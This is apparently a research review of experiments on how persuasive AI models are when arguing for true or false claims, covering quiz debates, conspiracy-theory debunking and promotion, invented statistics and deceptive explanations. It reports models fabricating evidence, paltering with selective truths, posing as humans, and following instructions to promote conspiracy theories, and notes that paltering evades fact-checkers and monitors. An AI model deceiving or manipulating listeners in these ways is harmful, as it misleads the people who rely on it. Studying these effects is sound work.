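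Quiz takers agreed with Claude 1.9 times as often when it argued for the right answer as when it argued for the wrong one. Liu and colleagues did not ask for an answer before the chat, so this apparent advantage for the truth counts people who would have chosen that side anyway. Without any argument from Claude, about 70% of people would have agreed with right answers and 30% with wrong ones, a higher ratio of 2.4. Claude's arguments therefore made people's answers a weaker guide to the truth than their unaided judgment was.

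The comparison with people who took the quiz alone is a better measure of the arguments' effect. Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for right answers and lowered it by 15.1 when it argued for wrong ones. The paid humans changed it by 7.8 points in each direction, and DeepSeek raised it by 8.3 and lowered it by 17.5. By this measure, none of the persuaders had a larger effect when arguing for right answers than for wrong ones.

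This measure has its own bias, because 70% of answers were already right, which left persuaders far more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to correct. If Claude only ever moved people toward its assigned side, it corrected about 41% of the answers that would have been wrong and spoiled about 22% of those that would have been right, a truth advantage of about 1.9 to 1. When the researchers removed twelve questions that more than 90% of people answered correctly on their own, Claude's gain from arguing for right answers grew to 15.3 points and its damage from arguing for wrong ones shrank to 10.9 points.

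Part of this advantage must come from what people already knew. Many of the people who would have answered correctly on their own knew the answer, and no argument was likely to convince them that, for example, Lassie Armstrong was the first person on the moon. Those who would have been wrong were often guessing and had little reason to stick to their answers. When quiz takers were less certain, Claude could invent details freely. It wrongly told one of them that Darwin had sailed on the Endeavour and that the Beagle was Captain Cook's ship.

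The quiz takers also became warier of Claude, although they did not learn the correct answers until the end. Their agreement with its wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while their agreement with its right answers did not clearly change. After quiz takers stayed at least 80% confident of a right answer despite Claude's arguments, their later agreement with Claude averaged 60.5%, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Agreement with human persuaders did not fall similarly. The quiz takers seem to have used their own knowledge as feedback, which GPT-4.5's listeners had not done.

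Liu and colleagues looked for features of the messages that might explain Claude's success. The feature with the strongest support was its use of words of total certainty, such as "absolutely" and "completely", which a persuader can add as easily to a false claim as to a true one. However, the analysis was exploratory, and DeepSeek used such words even more often without being more persuasive overall.

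### Why the results differ

The two groups of researchers seem to disagree about whether right answers are more persuasive, but they asked different people different questions. Jones and colleagues chose questions on which people's intuitions are wrong about half the time. The quiz questions were much easier. Average confidence was about 65% in both studies, but people taking the quizzes more often based their confidence on knowledge.

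The adviser's position differed too. In the final conversations with GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, it always opposed the participant, so it succeeded only when someone switched. In the first two experiments, it also opposed people on the subjects they were least sure about. In the quizzes, persuaders often argued for what the quiz taker already thought. The first three experiments by Jones and colleagues used students who received course credit, while the quiz takers were older adults with money at stake, which may have made them more careful. No experiment has varied these differences one at a time, so how much each contributed is unknown.

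In both sets of experiments, the models' lead over human persuaders was larger for wrong answers. Claude's agreement rate was 3 percentage points above the paid humans' for right answers and 10 points above for wrong ones. In the final conversations with GPT-5, the gaps were 13 and 30 points. This is partly because humans arguing for right answers already succeeded so often that the models had little room to do better. Even so, the better persuader has the lower likelihood ratio. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier work with the same pattern. Judges agreed more often with stronger models that argued for an assigned answer, and became less accurate as a result.

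The problem persists with newer models. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had Claude Opus 4.5 argue for true or false statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. The listeners were non-experts who could question the model. Their accuracy was 51% before the conversation and 49% afterwards. Since they started out about as likely to be right as wrong, their accuracy should have risen if the model had been much more persuasive when arguing for true statements than for false ones.

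### Right answers and good arguments

In these experiments, arguments for right answers were usually better in other respects too. In the study by Jones and colleagues, models made false statements in 94% of conversations when assigned a wrong answer, but in only 7% when assigned a right one. They also used mathematics and scientific principles more often when defending right answers. So when unsure listeners switched equally often to right and wrong answers, they failed to notice a large difference in the accuracy of the adviser's statements, as well as a difference in its conclusions.

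Persuaders paltered, meaning they misled people using only true statements, in just 51 of the 3,563 conversations. The prompt allowed lying, so they had little need to palter. A model that had to stick to accurate statements might palter much more, and these experiments can't show how well people would cope with that.

Some of the arguments for right answers were also bad. Human persuaders made false statements in 35% of the conversations in which they defended a right answer, compared with 5% for GPT-5. One person said that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity", and another said that Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall. GPT-5's errors were mostly wrong details in otherwise correct arguments. For example, it repeatedly said that Everest would be about 0.15 mm high on an Earth the size of a billiard ball, when the true figure is about 0.04 mm.

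Some wrong answers were too hard to defend. One question describes a sourdough starter that doubles every day and fills its jar on day 10, and asks when the jar was half full. The answer is day 9. When GPT-4.5 had to argue for day 5, it conceded in 54% of conversations. Concessions like this account for some of the truth advantage. Without them, the pooled success rates were 81% for right answers and 73% for wrong ones, a gap just short of statistical significance. But leaving them out may understate the advantage, since having to concede after a few questions is a sign that the position is weak.

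Wrong answers can be more persuasive than right ones when the truth is counterintuitive. The repeating decimal 0.999… equals 1, but persuaders did better when they argued that it doesn't.

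## Conversations for and against conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories attribute events to secret plots by powerful people. The psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand suspected that most believers had never heard a good answer to their particular reasons, although the usual view, according to MIT Sloan's *Can AI talk us out of conspiracy theories?* (2024), was that such beliefs meet deep psychological needs and so can't be changed with facts. To give such answers, a human debunker would need to know the details of every version of every theory, whereas a language model has been trained on text about most of them.

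### Talking believers out of their theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo summarised the belief, and each participant rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The model then spent three rounds of conversation trying to talk the treatment group out of their beliefs, replying to the evidence they had given. A control group talked to the model about something unrelated. The conversations averaged 8.4 minutes.

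Among 2,044 believers, the conversations reduced belief by about 20% in relative terms, so someone who began at 80 would typically end at about 64. The effect was still there two months later. It was smaller among people who considered the theory central to their worldview, but their belief also fell somewhat. Under the elaboration likelihood model, a change that lasts this long suggests that people had thought about what they were told.

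MIT Sloan described about one in four participants as having "disavowed" their theory, while the Los Angeles Times (2024) wrote that more than a quarter came to feel uncertain about it. "Uncertain" is more accurate, because the measure counted anyone whose confidence had fallen below 50, and a person who ends at 45 still thinks the theory is nearly as likely as not.

The model's claims were unusually accurate. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* reports that a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of them true, 0.8% misleading and none false.

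In June 2026 the journal *Science* attached an expression of concern to the study. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. In September the researchers posted corrected data, which still show a drop in belief of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). The errors therefore give little reason to doubt the main finding.

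### Facts, tone and the identity of the speaker

Besides presenting evidence, the model in these conversations is polite and patient, and it summarises the person's view respectfully. To find out which part mattered, the same three researchers ran eight versions of the conversation with 1,297 people in *Just the facts* (2025). In some versions they told participants that the AI would try to change their minds, or asked them to debate it. In others the AI kept its replies short, or offered information without otherwise trying to persuade. Belief still fell in all of these, but not when the researchers told the model to persuade people without presenting counter-evidence.

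Rapport and politeness alone were therefore not enough. Most people who felt persuaded said the reason was the model's use of evidence, and more open-minded thinkers changed their views more. But the experiment removed all the facts and never replaced them with false ones, so its results don't show whether people recognise good evidence or respond to anything that looks like evidence.

People may also have listened because the speaker was a machine, which they may see as having no political side and no opinion of them. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert". Both groups were talking to GPT-4o. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points on average, and belief in other claims that experts reject, such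 as pseudoscientific ones, fell by 5. Neither the label nor a more human tone made a detectable difference. Some participants saw through the "expert" label, but leaving them out didn't change the result.

Boissin said in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) that a human with the same knowledge could probably have done as well as the AI, although few people could gather so much information during a conversation.

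Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, got a different result with 554 British and American participants recruited for their negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 argued against each person's COVID-19 conspiracy theory. The researchers presented it either as an AI or as a human (a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker), with delays and occasional spelling mistakes to make the human version more believable. Compared with a control group, participants' confidence in the theory fell by 8 points when the model was labelled an AI and by 14 when it was labelled a human.

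The model had the same instructions under both labels, so better arguments probably don't explain the extra 6 points. Participants rated the supposed human as more neutral, and this seemed to account for much of the difference. It is reasonable to give more weight to a neutral speaker, but here the neutrality was part of the deception. The researchers also excluded 87 people who doubted they were talking to a human, and those who remained may have been easier to persuade. Ballot and colleagues suggest their results differ from the earlier ones because health matters more to people, or because people have become warier of chatbots. In both studies, the effect did not depend on people knowing that the speaker was an AI.

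### Theories that are only days old

Decades of investigation have produced detailed rebuttals of theories about the moon landing or the assassination of John F. Kennedy. If the model persuades people by retrieving these rebuttals, it should do badly with a theory that is a week old. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested this after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and again after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The two experiments took place within eleven days of the events and involved 472 and 1,042 Americans who suspected a conspiracy.

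In studies of conspiracy beliefs about the Trump shooting and the Kirk killing, some participants discussed their suspicions with a version of Google's Gemini, which tried to reduce them. Others read a list of 15 fact-checked statements about the event, and a control group debated with the model whether cats or dogs make better companions. Compared with the control group, the conversations about the suspicions lowered belief by 7.0 points after the Trump shooting and 7.5 after the Kirk killing. The lists lowered it by only about 1 point each time.

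The model adapted to how much was known about each event. Almost nothing had come out about the man who shot at Trump, so the model relied less on facts and logic than it did in conversations about older theories. It more often urged caution, asked people what would support their suspicions, and recommended reliable sources. More was public about the Kirk killing, and the model argued about it much as it did about older theories.

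This can be reconciled with the earlier finding that conversations without counter-evidence fail. When nobody knows why a gunman acted, the lack of evidence for a plot is itself relevant, and "wait until more is known" is a good argument. The conversations after the Trump shooting lowered belief in a plot without raising trust in the official explanation, which was appropriate because there was hardly an official explanation to trust. However, the experiment did not vary the model's tactics, so we can't tell which of them worked. In 34 conversations the model wrongly insisted that Kirk had not been murdered.

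Any lasting benefit was weaker. Two months after the first Trump shooting, people who had had the debunking conversation were less likely to suspect that the truth about a second attempt would stay hidden. A month after the Kirk experiment, the conversation had made no difference to suspicions about a mass shooting at a Michigan church. It seemed to lower belief in other popular conspiracy theories by about 3 points, but this result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for who returned for the follow-up.

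Costello, Rabb and colleagues point out that an unfolding event might involve a real conspiracy, in which case one would hope that debunking fails. Their experiments can't show whether it would. In all the studies so far, the model argued only against the theories, so they estimate how well a model persuades people of what is probably true, but not how well it persuades them of what is probably false.

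### The same model arguing the other side

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested arguments both for and against conspiracy theories in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. They asked each participant to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and kept only those whose belief was between 25 and 75 out of 100. They then randomly assigned a model to argue that the theory was true or that it was false. Choosing undecided people meant that the same kind of listener heard both sides. If believers had heard one side and sceptics the other, differences between the two groups could have explained the results.

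The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o from which the research organisation FAR.AI had removed the safeguards. The instructions allowed the model to invent evidence whether it was arguing for or against a conspiracy theory. The consent form warned participants that what they read might not be accurate.

Belief in a conspiracy theory rose by 13.7 points when the model promoted it and fell by 12.1 when the model argued against it. The difference in size between the two effects could easily be due to chance. In one conversation, a participant was unsure whether the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. The model cited supposed classified documents and laboratory tests that had found barium and aluminium in air samples. The participant's belief went from 49 to 99, and they wrote that "everyone needs to stand up and help with change". Promoting one theory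 also raised belief in theories the conversation had not mentioned, just as debunking one lowered it.

The second experiment used the ordinary GPT-4o, and OpenAI's safeguards did not stop it from promoting conspiracy theories. The results were almost the same as in the first experiment. Belief rose by 11.9 points when the model argued for a conspiracy theory and fell by 12.9 when it argued against one.

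Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that a model that can lie persuades undecided people of a conspiracy theory about as well as it persuades them that the theory is false. Similarly, unsure participants in experiments by Jones and colleagues followed right and wrong advice about equally often. Right answers had an advantage in those experiments mainly among people who started out confident. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues left such people out, so their results may understate how well a convinced sceptic would resist persuasion.

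The equality is less exact than it looks, partly because none of the four experiments had a control group. If belief would have drifted down by a point anyway, the true effects in the first experiment would be 14.7 and 11.1 points. An upward drift would bring them closer together. The theories also vary in how likely they are to be true. Participants chose them freely, and one common topic was whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which is far less settled than whether the moon landing was staged. The researchers treat the theories as claims with little evidence, not as certain falsehoods, so a participant who became more confident in one did not necessarily move away from the truth.

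Even so, the model's equal success in arguing for and against conspiracy theories does not depend on the doubtful cases. Belief that the American government was behind the attacks of 11 September 2001 rose by 19 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 26 when it argued against it, though this sample had only 43 people. For theories about the Kennedy assassination, with 178 people, the rise and the fall were both about 14 points.

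### How accurate the claims were, and how listeners rated them

Another model with access to the web scored the claims in each conversation from 0 for false to 100 for true. In the first experiment, 26.5% of the claims supporting the promoting model's side scored below 40, compared with 11.8% for the debunking model. This difference did not affect the average change in belief. Listeners had little chance to look anything up, since the conversation typically lasted five minutes.

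Participants did not sense that anything was wrong with the model promoting conspiracy theories. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments as stronger than the debunking model's, at 4.11 out of 5 against 3.84. They also rated it as more informative and more collaborative, and saw the two models as about equally unbiased. Their trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but more after the promoting ones. The second experiment produced the same pattern, except that the gap in perceived collaboration was smaller.

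One sentence in the paper contradicts this, stating that listeners rated the AI 0.23 standard deviations higher on a combined scale when it was debunking. That figure pools conversations from all four experiments in which the model did as instructed. But listeners in the first two experiments, who make up about half of all participants, rated the promoting AI higher by at least a quarter of a standard deviation. The abstract and discussion also report higher ratings for the promoting AI. For the pooled figure to be right, listeners in the other two experiments would have had to rate the debunking AI higher by about 0.7 standard deviations, a very large reversal. The sentence most likely has the two sides swapped, though only the underlying data could confirm it.

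The promoting model may have had an easier task. Participants had picked theories they found partly believable, so it could agree with them, while the debunking model had to disagree. The promoting model's claims were probably also more surprising, and people may take novelty as a sign of a strong argument. Whatever the reason, perceived argument strength would have been a poor guide to argument quality here, because the model whose arguments seemed stronger also made more false claims.

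### Only true claims

In the third experiment, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues kept the ordinary GPT-4o but removed its permission to invent evidence and told it to "always use accurate and truthful arguments". The average gain from promoting a theory fell to about 4.6 points, but debunking worked as well as before.

This happened partly because the model changed sides. In 14.8% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote the theory, it did not, often because it began to lay out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, it was 64% as persuasive as under the ordinary instructions. The researchers attribute most of the reduction to the model changing sides, but by their own figures, the weaker persuasion accounts for slightly more than half of it.

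An advantage for the truth began to appear when the model was not allowed to make things up. The researchers compared conversations in which the model had agreed to promote a conspiracy theory with conversations in which it debunked a theory it would also have agreed to promote. Debunking was still about 3 points more effective, although this analysis was exploratory and the result only just reached statistical significance. The result fits the idea that true conclusions have more good evidence to support them, and that a persuader who is allowed to lie can make up the difference.

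The advantage was small because a model can mislead people without lying, by paltering, which means selecting true statements that give a false impression. For example, a committee of the US House of Representatives did conclude in 1979 that Kennedy was probably killed as the result of a conspiracy. Someone who hears only this is misled, because the finding rested largely on a sound recording that seemed to contain a shot from a second gunman. In 1982, a panel of the National Academy of Sciences concluded that the sounds came from about a minute after the assassination.

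Bayes' theorem shows how much a selection of true facts can mislead a listener. Suppose twenty independent facts bear on a theory, of which five each double the odds that it is true and fifteen each halve them. Someone who starts at 50% and learns all twenty should end at odds of about 1,000 to 1 against the theory. If she hears only the five, the odds become 32 to 1 in favour, and she is 97% confident. A fact-checker would pass every claim she heard, and she updated correctly on each one. Her only mistake was to treat them as a fair sample. If she had known that the speaker would report only supporting facts, and that almost any theory has five of them, hearing them should barely have changed her confidence.

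Costello, Pelrine and colleagues distinguish local truth, which belongs to each claim, from global truth, which belongs to the conclusion. The two were only loosely connected in their data. In all three GPT-4o experiments, most of the information the model gave in favour of conspiracy theories was accurate. In the quarter of conspiracy-promoting conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second, close to the overall averages.

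The corresponding rise in the third experiment was only 5.1 points. Since all of these conversations were among the most accurate in their experiments, the new instructions probably did more than remove false claims. They also asked for logical accuracy, so the model may have claimed less certainty or mentioned evidence against the theory. Some theories also have more true facts in their favour than others, and an unrestricted model may have kept to the truth mostly when arguing for those. An experiment that varied honesty about individual facts separately from completeness could distinguish these explanations, but nobody has yet run one on conspiracy theories.

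This makes paltering hard to police, because a fact-checker or an automatic monitor would have to identify what the speaker left out, which requires knowing the whole subject.

### Models that decline to mislead

The fourth experiment used four leading models of the time with their normal safeguards, and the instructions again permitted them to invent evidence.

| Model | Argued for the theory when told to | False claims when told to argue for it | Average change in belief when told to argue for it |
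|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

When told to argue against the theory, Claude lowered belief by 17.1 points, Grok by 18.5 and Gemini by 25.3. On average, these three models moved belief by almost the same amount whether they argued for or against the theory, about 20 points each way. Both effects were larger than GPT-4o's. But the newer models also wrote about twice as much per conversation as the ordinary GPT-4o, and their participants were about ten years younger on average, so better persuasion may not explain all of the increase.

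Among the three models that followed the instructions, the one that made the fewest false claims persuaded people most. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but Claude was more persuasive than Gemini and made false claims less often.

By contrast, when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was told to promote a conspiracy theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in another 15.6%. People who talked to it became less inclined to believe the theory, whichever side it had been told to take.

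This protection differs from that of having discerning listeners, which would raise the likelihood ratio. GPT-5.2's listeners may be no better at telling good cases from bad ones, but they hear fewer bad ones. Suppose a model is told to promote conspiracy theories half the time and debunk them the other half, and it always follows the instruction to debunk. At GPT-5.2's rates, about 88% of the conversations in which it takes a side would be against the theory. Even with a likelihood ratio of 1, a persuaded listener would then have an 88% chance of having moved away from the theory, compared with 50% if the model always obeyed.

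This protection depends on the developer and on the person giving the instructions. GPT-4o told the truth more often because the researchers asked it to, and someone who wants to mislead people would not ask. A listener usually can't see the instructions, so she can't tell whether the model was asked to be truthful.

When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues pooled the four experiments, people who trusted AI more shifted their beliefs further in whichever direction the model argued. Frequent AI users tended to shift less, while political views and age made no reliable difference. Because trust in AI makes people easier both to correct and to deceive, it would help them reach the truth only if the models they trusted were mostly honest.

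### Correction after deception

For ethical reasons, everyone who had talked to a model promoting a conspiracy theory also received a correction. They first read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information, then talked to a new instance of GPT-4o that had the transcript of the earlier conversation and instructions to rebut each false claim in it.

In the first experiment, belief fell by 17.7 points after the correction and ended about 6 points below its level at the start of the experiment. In the second, it fell by 14.6 points and ended about 3 points below. So the new beliefs formed during a few minutes of persuasion could still be reversed.

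It is less clear why belief in the conspiracy theories fell. The written warning alone might explain much of the drop, since learning that an adviser has lied is a good reason to discard what it said. The correction also followed immediately, and participants could not skip it. Outside an experiment, people who have been misled often never find out, and a correction that arrives weeks later might do less.

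The fourth experiment also gave the correcting conversation to people who had heard the debunking side, and their belief in the conspiracy theory stayed down. This rules out the possibility that any second conversation cancels the first. But the correcting model always aimed to be accurate, so it would usually have agreed with the debunking model and disagreed with the promoting one. The results would look much the same if people followed the last AI they talked to. To find out whether listeners favour honest corrections, researchers would need to follow an honest debunking with a dishonest "correction" and see whether people resisted it.

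### Large changes of mind and public posts

Debunking and promoting shifted beliefs equally on average, but debunking produced more very large shifts. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the debunking side shifted by at least 40 points, compared with 8% of those who heard the promoting side. Smaller shifts were more common when the model promoted the theory, which persuaded many people that it might be true, while debunking led a smaller number to drop it almost completely. The newer models in the fourth experiment also produced more very large shifts when debunking.

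The likelihood ratio therefore depends on how much change counts as being persuaded. It is about 2 for shifts of 40 points or more, and slightly below 1 for shifts of 10 or 20 points. If a model is equally likely to argue for either side, the chance that a listener who moved at least 40 points moved toward the better-supported conclusion is about two in three.

This is the best sign in these experiments that some listeners respond to the quality of the case. A false theory may have a flaw that leaves little to believe once someone points it out, and a true account has no such flaw for a dishonest persuader to use. But the scale may also explain some of the difference. Someone who starts at 65 can fall by 40 points but can't rise by 40, and people in the debunking group of the first experiment started at 55 on average, so they had slightly more room for a large change.

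The gap between debunking and promotion was wider in what people were willing to say publicly. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the proportion who would probably share a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the proportion who would probably share one against it rose by 22. After a model promoted the theory, the proportion who would probably share a supporting post rose by about 9 points with Claude or Grok and 4 with Gemini, but none of these increases was statistically significant. In the conversations where the model followed its instructions, debunking shifted posts about three times as much as promotion did.

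Costello, Pelrine and colleagues describe this as a truth advantage in what people share. It could limit the harm a persuasive model does, because someone who comes to believe a theory but doesn't post about it is less likely to spread it. But it isn't good evidence that listeners could tell better arguments from worse ones. Their beliefs had moved equally far in both directions, and the gap in sharing was just as large among people whose beliefs had not moved toward the AI's side at all. Something other than conviction must have made them cautious. They may have worried that sharing a false story would hurt their reputations, a risk that is easier to see after a model has listed the theory's problems. The posts were also hypothetical, so these are differences in what people said they would do.

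## Messages written to deceive or to argue badly

When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told GPT-4o to keep to the truth, it became worse at promoting conspiracy theories, but the instruction changed several things about its arguments at once. Other researchers have varied the arguments directly by having models invent statistics, give reasons that don't support the conclusion, or deliver false advice in a chattier tone.

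### Permission to invent evidence

In April 2024, Anthropic published an early experiment of this kind, *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*. Anthropic's models wrote arguments of about 250 words for 56 claims on emerging issues such as online content moderation and the ethics of space exploration. Four prompts asked, respectively, for a compelling case, an expert writer's mix of rhetorical techniques, convincing logical reasoning, and an argument that could include made-up facts, statistics and "credible" sources. Participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7 before and after reading an argument for it.

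The deceptive prompt produced the most persuasive arguments overall, ahead of the logical one. Logical reasoning and evidence, even inaccurate evidence, worked better than rhetoric and emotional language. Most people either kept their original rating or raised it by one point, which left little room for large differences between the prompts.

The deceptive prompt was meant to change whether the claims were true. The arguments were all about the same length, but a model that can invent statistics can also include more of them and make them more striking. Readers may have responded to how much evidence there seemed to be, which also made messages more persuasive in the older research on human audiences.

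Anthropic also had a model argue against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and people's ratings hardly changed. Readers could therefore resist an argument when they already knew its conclusion was false. They lacked this protection on the emerging issues, where few of them had settled views.

In *Tailored Truths*, Timm, Talele and Haimes (2025) tested invented statistics in live debates with only 33 participants, using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to argue against each person's initial opinion. The plain version gave the model no particular strategy, while another told it to use realistic statistics with sources, and to make them up if real ones didn't exist.

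The plain debates moved people by 0.78 points on a 7-point scale, and the debates with invented statistics moved them by 0.82. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.45 points, so the true difference could be more than half a point in either direction, which is most of the effect. The experiment therefore can't show whether inventing statistics helps, hurts or makes no difference. Settling that would need a much larger sample, like the one Hackenburg and colleagues had when they told a model to use fabricated information.

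The largest shift, 1.15 points, came from a version that combined invented statistics with details of the participant's background and personality. Timm and colleagues suggest that well-targeted statistics can be highly persuasive. But this version also had several copies of the model plan each reply in private, and its margin of error overlaps with those of the other versions. The transcripts also show how an invented statistic can fail. When a participant wanted companies to be more open about their effect on the climate, the model cited how much reporting would cost those companies, which was unlikely to matter much to that person.

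### Explanations that do not support the verdict

To find out whether people notice bad reasoning, researchers have to separate it from false facts. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) came closest to doing this. Its 589 American participants each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI then gave its verdict on each headline, which was wrong about half the time, and participants could revise their ratings. Some participants saw only the verdict, while others also saw a short explanation that OpenAI's GPT-3 had written by completing a sentence such as "This is true because".

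The average ratings below follow from the study's regression results.

| Headlines | Correct verdict alone | Correct verdict with explanation | Wrong verdict alone | Wrong verdict with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 3.62 | 3.77 | 2.61 | 2.36 |
| False | 1.68 | 1.61 | 2.39 | 2.64 |

People who read explanations for the wrong verdicts ended up believing false headlines more than true ones. But most of the AI's influence didn't depend on explanations. For true headlines, the gap in belief between correct and wrong verdicts was about 1.0 points without explanations and 1.4 with them, so roughly 70% of the effect looks like deference to the AI. People who trusted AI more were more influenced by wrong verdicts, but the extra effect of explanations was not detectably larger for them.

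Deceptive explanations also changed ratings more than honest ones did, by an extra 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. This is only limited evidence that deceptive explanations are more persuasive, because someone who has already rated a headline about right has little to change after an honest explanation, while a deceptive one pushes their rating the other way. An undecided reader might find the two equally convincing.

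Danry and colleagues also sorted the explanations by their logic, counting one as valid if its truth would guarantee the verdict and invalid if its truth would have no bearing on the verdict. For example, one false headline said that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of abortions and other healthcare, had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". GPT-3 defended it by describing a bus tour for a campaign with a different name. Even if the tour was real, it wouldn't make the headline true. A reader who noticed the problem should ignore the explanation and consider only how much to trust the verdict.

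The validity of an explanation seemed to matter for false headlines. Belief was 0.92 points higher after wrong verdicts than after correct ones when the explanations were valid, but only 0.57 points higher when they were invalid. For true headlines, wrong verdicts lowered belief by about 1.2 points whether or not the explanations were valid. Danry and colleagues suggest that people need a logical explanation to accept a falsehood but not to doubt a truth.

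The evidence for this is thin. The study used only 28 headlines, each with one deceptive explanation, so the valid and invalid explanations belonged to different headlines. The headlines with invalid explanations may have been harder to believe. The published results also seem to include people who saw no explanations, although the text says the analysis left them out. The table lists 11,780 ratings, the total for all 589 participants.

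An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), also covers about 600 people who judged trivia instead of headlines. For them, explanations added no detectable effect to that of a wrong verdict, and whether the explanations were valid made no clear difference. But the researchers had the wrong answer to at least one trivia item. An aeroplane's black box is bright orange, but they treated it as true that the box is black and classed the explanation that it is orange as deceptive.

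The experiment's main strength is that it controlled for style. The honest and deceptive explanations did not differ measurably in length, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity, and each came with the same kind of unqualified verdict. Differences in style therefore probably don't explain why people followed the deceptive ones.

### Eight deceptive strategies

Yeo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?*, compared a wider range of faults. They collected 3,360 deceptive arguments written by models from four families (Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek) and sorted the methods of deception into eight strategies.

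| Strategy | What the argument does |
|---|---|
| Information manipulation | Invents facts or presents only part of the data |
| Logical fallacies | Uses premises that don't support the conclusion |
| Topic manipulation | Changes the subject, or attacks opponents or a distorted version of their view |
| Uncertainty exploitation | Keeps the claim vague and demands that others disprove it |
| Emotional manipulation | Uses feelings such as fear or hope in place of reasons |
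| Appeal to social norms | Relies on what most people do or believe |
| Manipulative framing | Uses loaded words and metaphors to bias the reader |
| Authority misuse | Invents expert support or takes it out of context |

The researchers then divided 602 people into ten groups. Eight groups read arguments that each used a single strategy, a ninth read arguments that combined three, and a control group read arguments that used only factual information. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all the arguments, at 250 to 300 words each. Every participant read ten, half supporting their existing view and half opposing it.

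Only information manipulation and uncertainty exploitation changed minds significantly more than the factual arguments did, and only when the argument opposed the reader's view. In those cases, information manipulation moved people toward the argument's side 70% of the time, uncertainty exploitation 57%, and authority misuse 40%. Combining strategies was no more effective than using the best single one.

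The deceptive arguments were more persuasive than the factual ones, so the likelihood ratio for information manipulation was below 1 if a good case is one that sticks to the facts. The strategy covers both inventing facts and misleading with true ones, and it isn't clear which was responsible. The arguments were similar in length, but a writer can make an invented figure as impressive as they like, and Yeo and colleagues did not separate the effect of the claims being false from the effect of their being striking or precise.

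Uncertainty exploitation is the faulty reasoning that a claim is true because nobody has disproved it. One example combined the claim that the side effects of banning petrol cars were "mostly based on speculation" with the question of whether the world had time to wait for better electric ones. The success of uncertainty exploitation is evidence that people don't generally notice bad inferences.

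The result for logical fallacies is harder to interpret. Fallacious arguments did not significantly outperform factual ones, but this doesn't mean that readers noticed the bad reasoning. If readers had penalised it, the fallacious arguments should have done worse than the factual ones, so about equal performance would mean that the flaws did not make them less persuasive. The groups had only about 60 people each, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

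Some of the fallacies were also fairly mild. One argument was that since journalists are legally responsible for their articles, social media platforms should be responsible for what appears on their services. The analogy is weak, because platforms don't write most of their content, but a reasonable person might still give it some weight.

People who knew more about a topic were less affected by information manipulation and uncertainty exploitation. People who scored well on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether they stop to check an intuitive answer, were more resistant to topic manipulation and manipulative framing. This makes sense, since a reader needs some knowledge of the subject to recognise a false statistic but can notice a change of subject by reading carefully. In the headline experiment, however, cognitive reflection did not detectably protect people from deceptive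 explanations.

Yeo and colleagues also asked ten people to think aloud as they read. One called a statistic "too absurdly high" but still thought the situation it described was possible. Another, who at first strongly opposed a ban on petrol cars, read that electric cars would cut toxic emissions by over 90%. He doubted the number but moved to a neutral position.

These readers suspected a false premise and were still persuaded. This can be reasonable if the argument raises a plausible consideration the reader hadn't thought of. Electric cars do reduce exhaust fumes, whatever the exact figure. But whether a ban is worthwhile depends partly on the size of the benefit, and without the figure the argument gave little idea of how large it was.

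### Propaganda that readers could check

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, varied reasoning and tone in a task where participants could see the relevant facts. The 320 participants read a table of facts about a student or a worker, along with GPT-4o's prediction of whether the student would pass a class or whether the worker earned more than a certain amount. The predictions were right about 70% of the time. Participants then made their own choice and learned whether it was correct.

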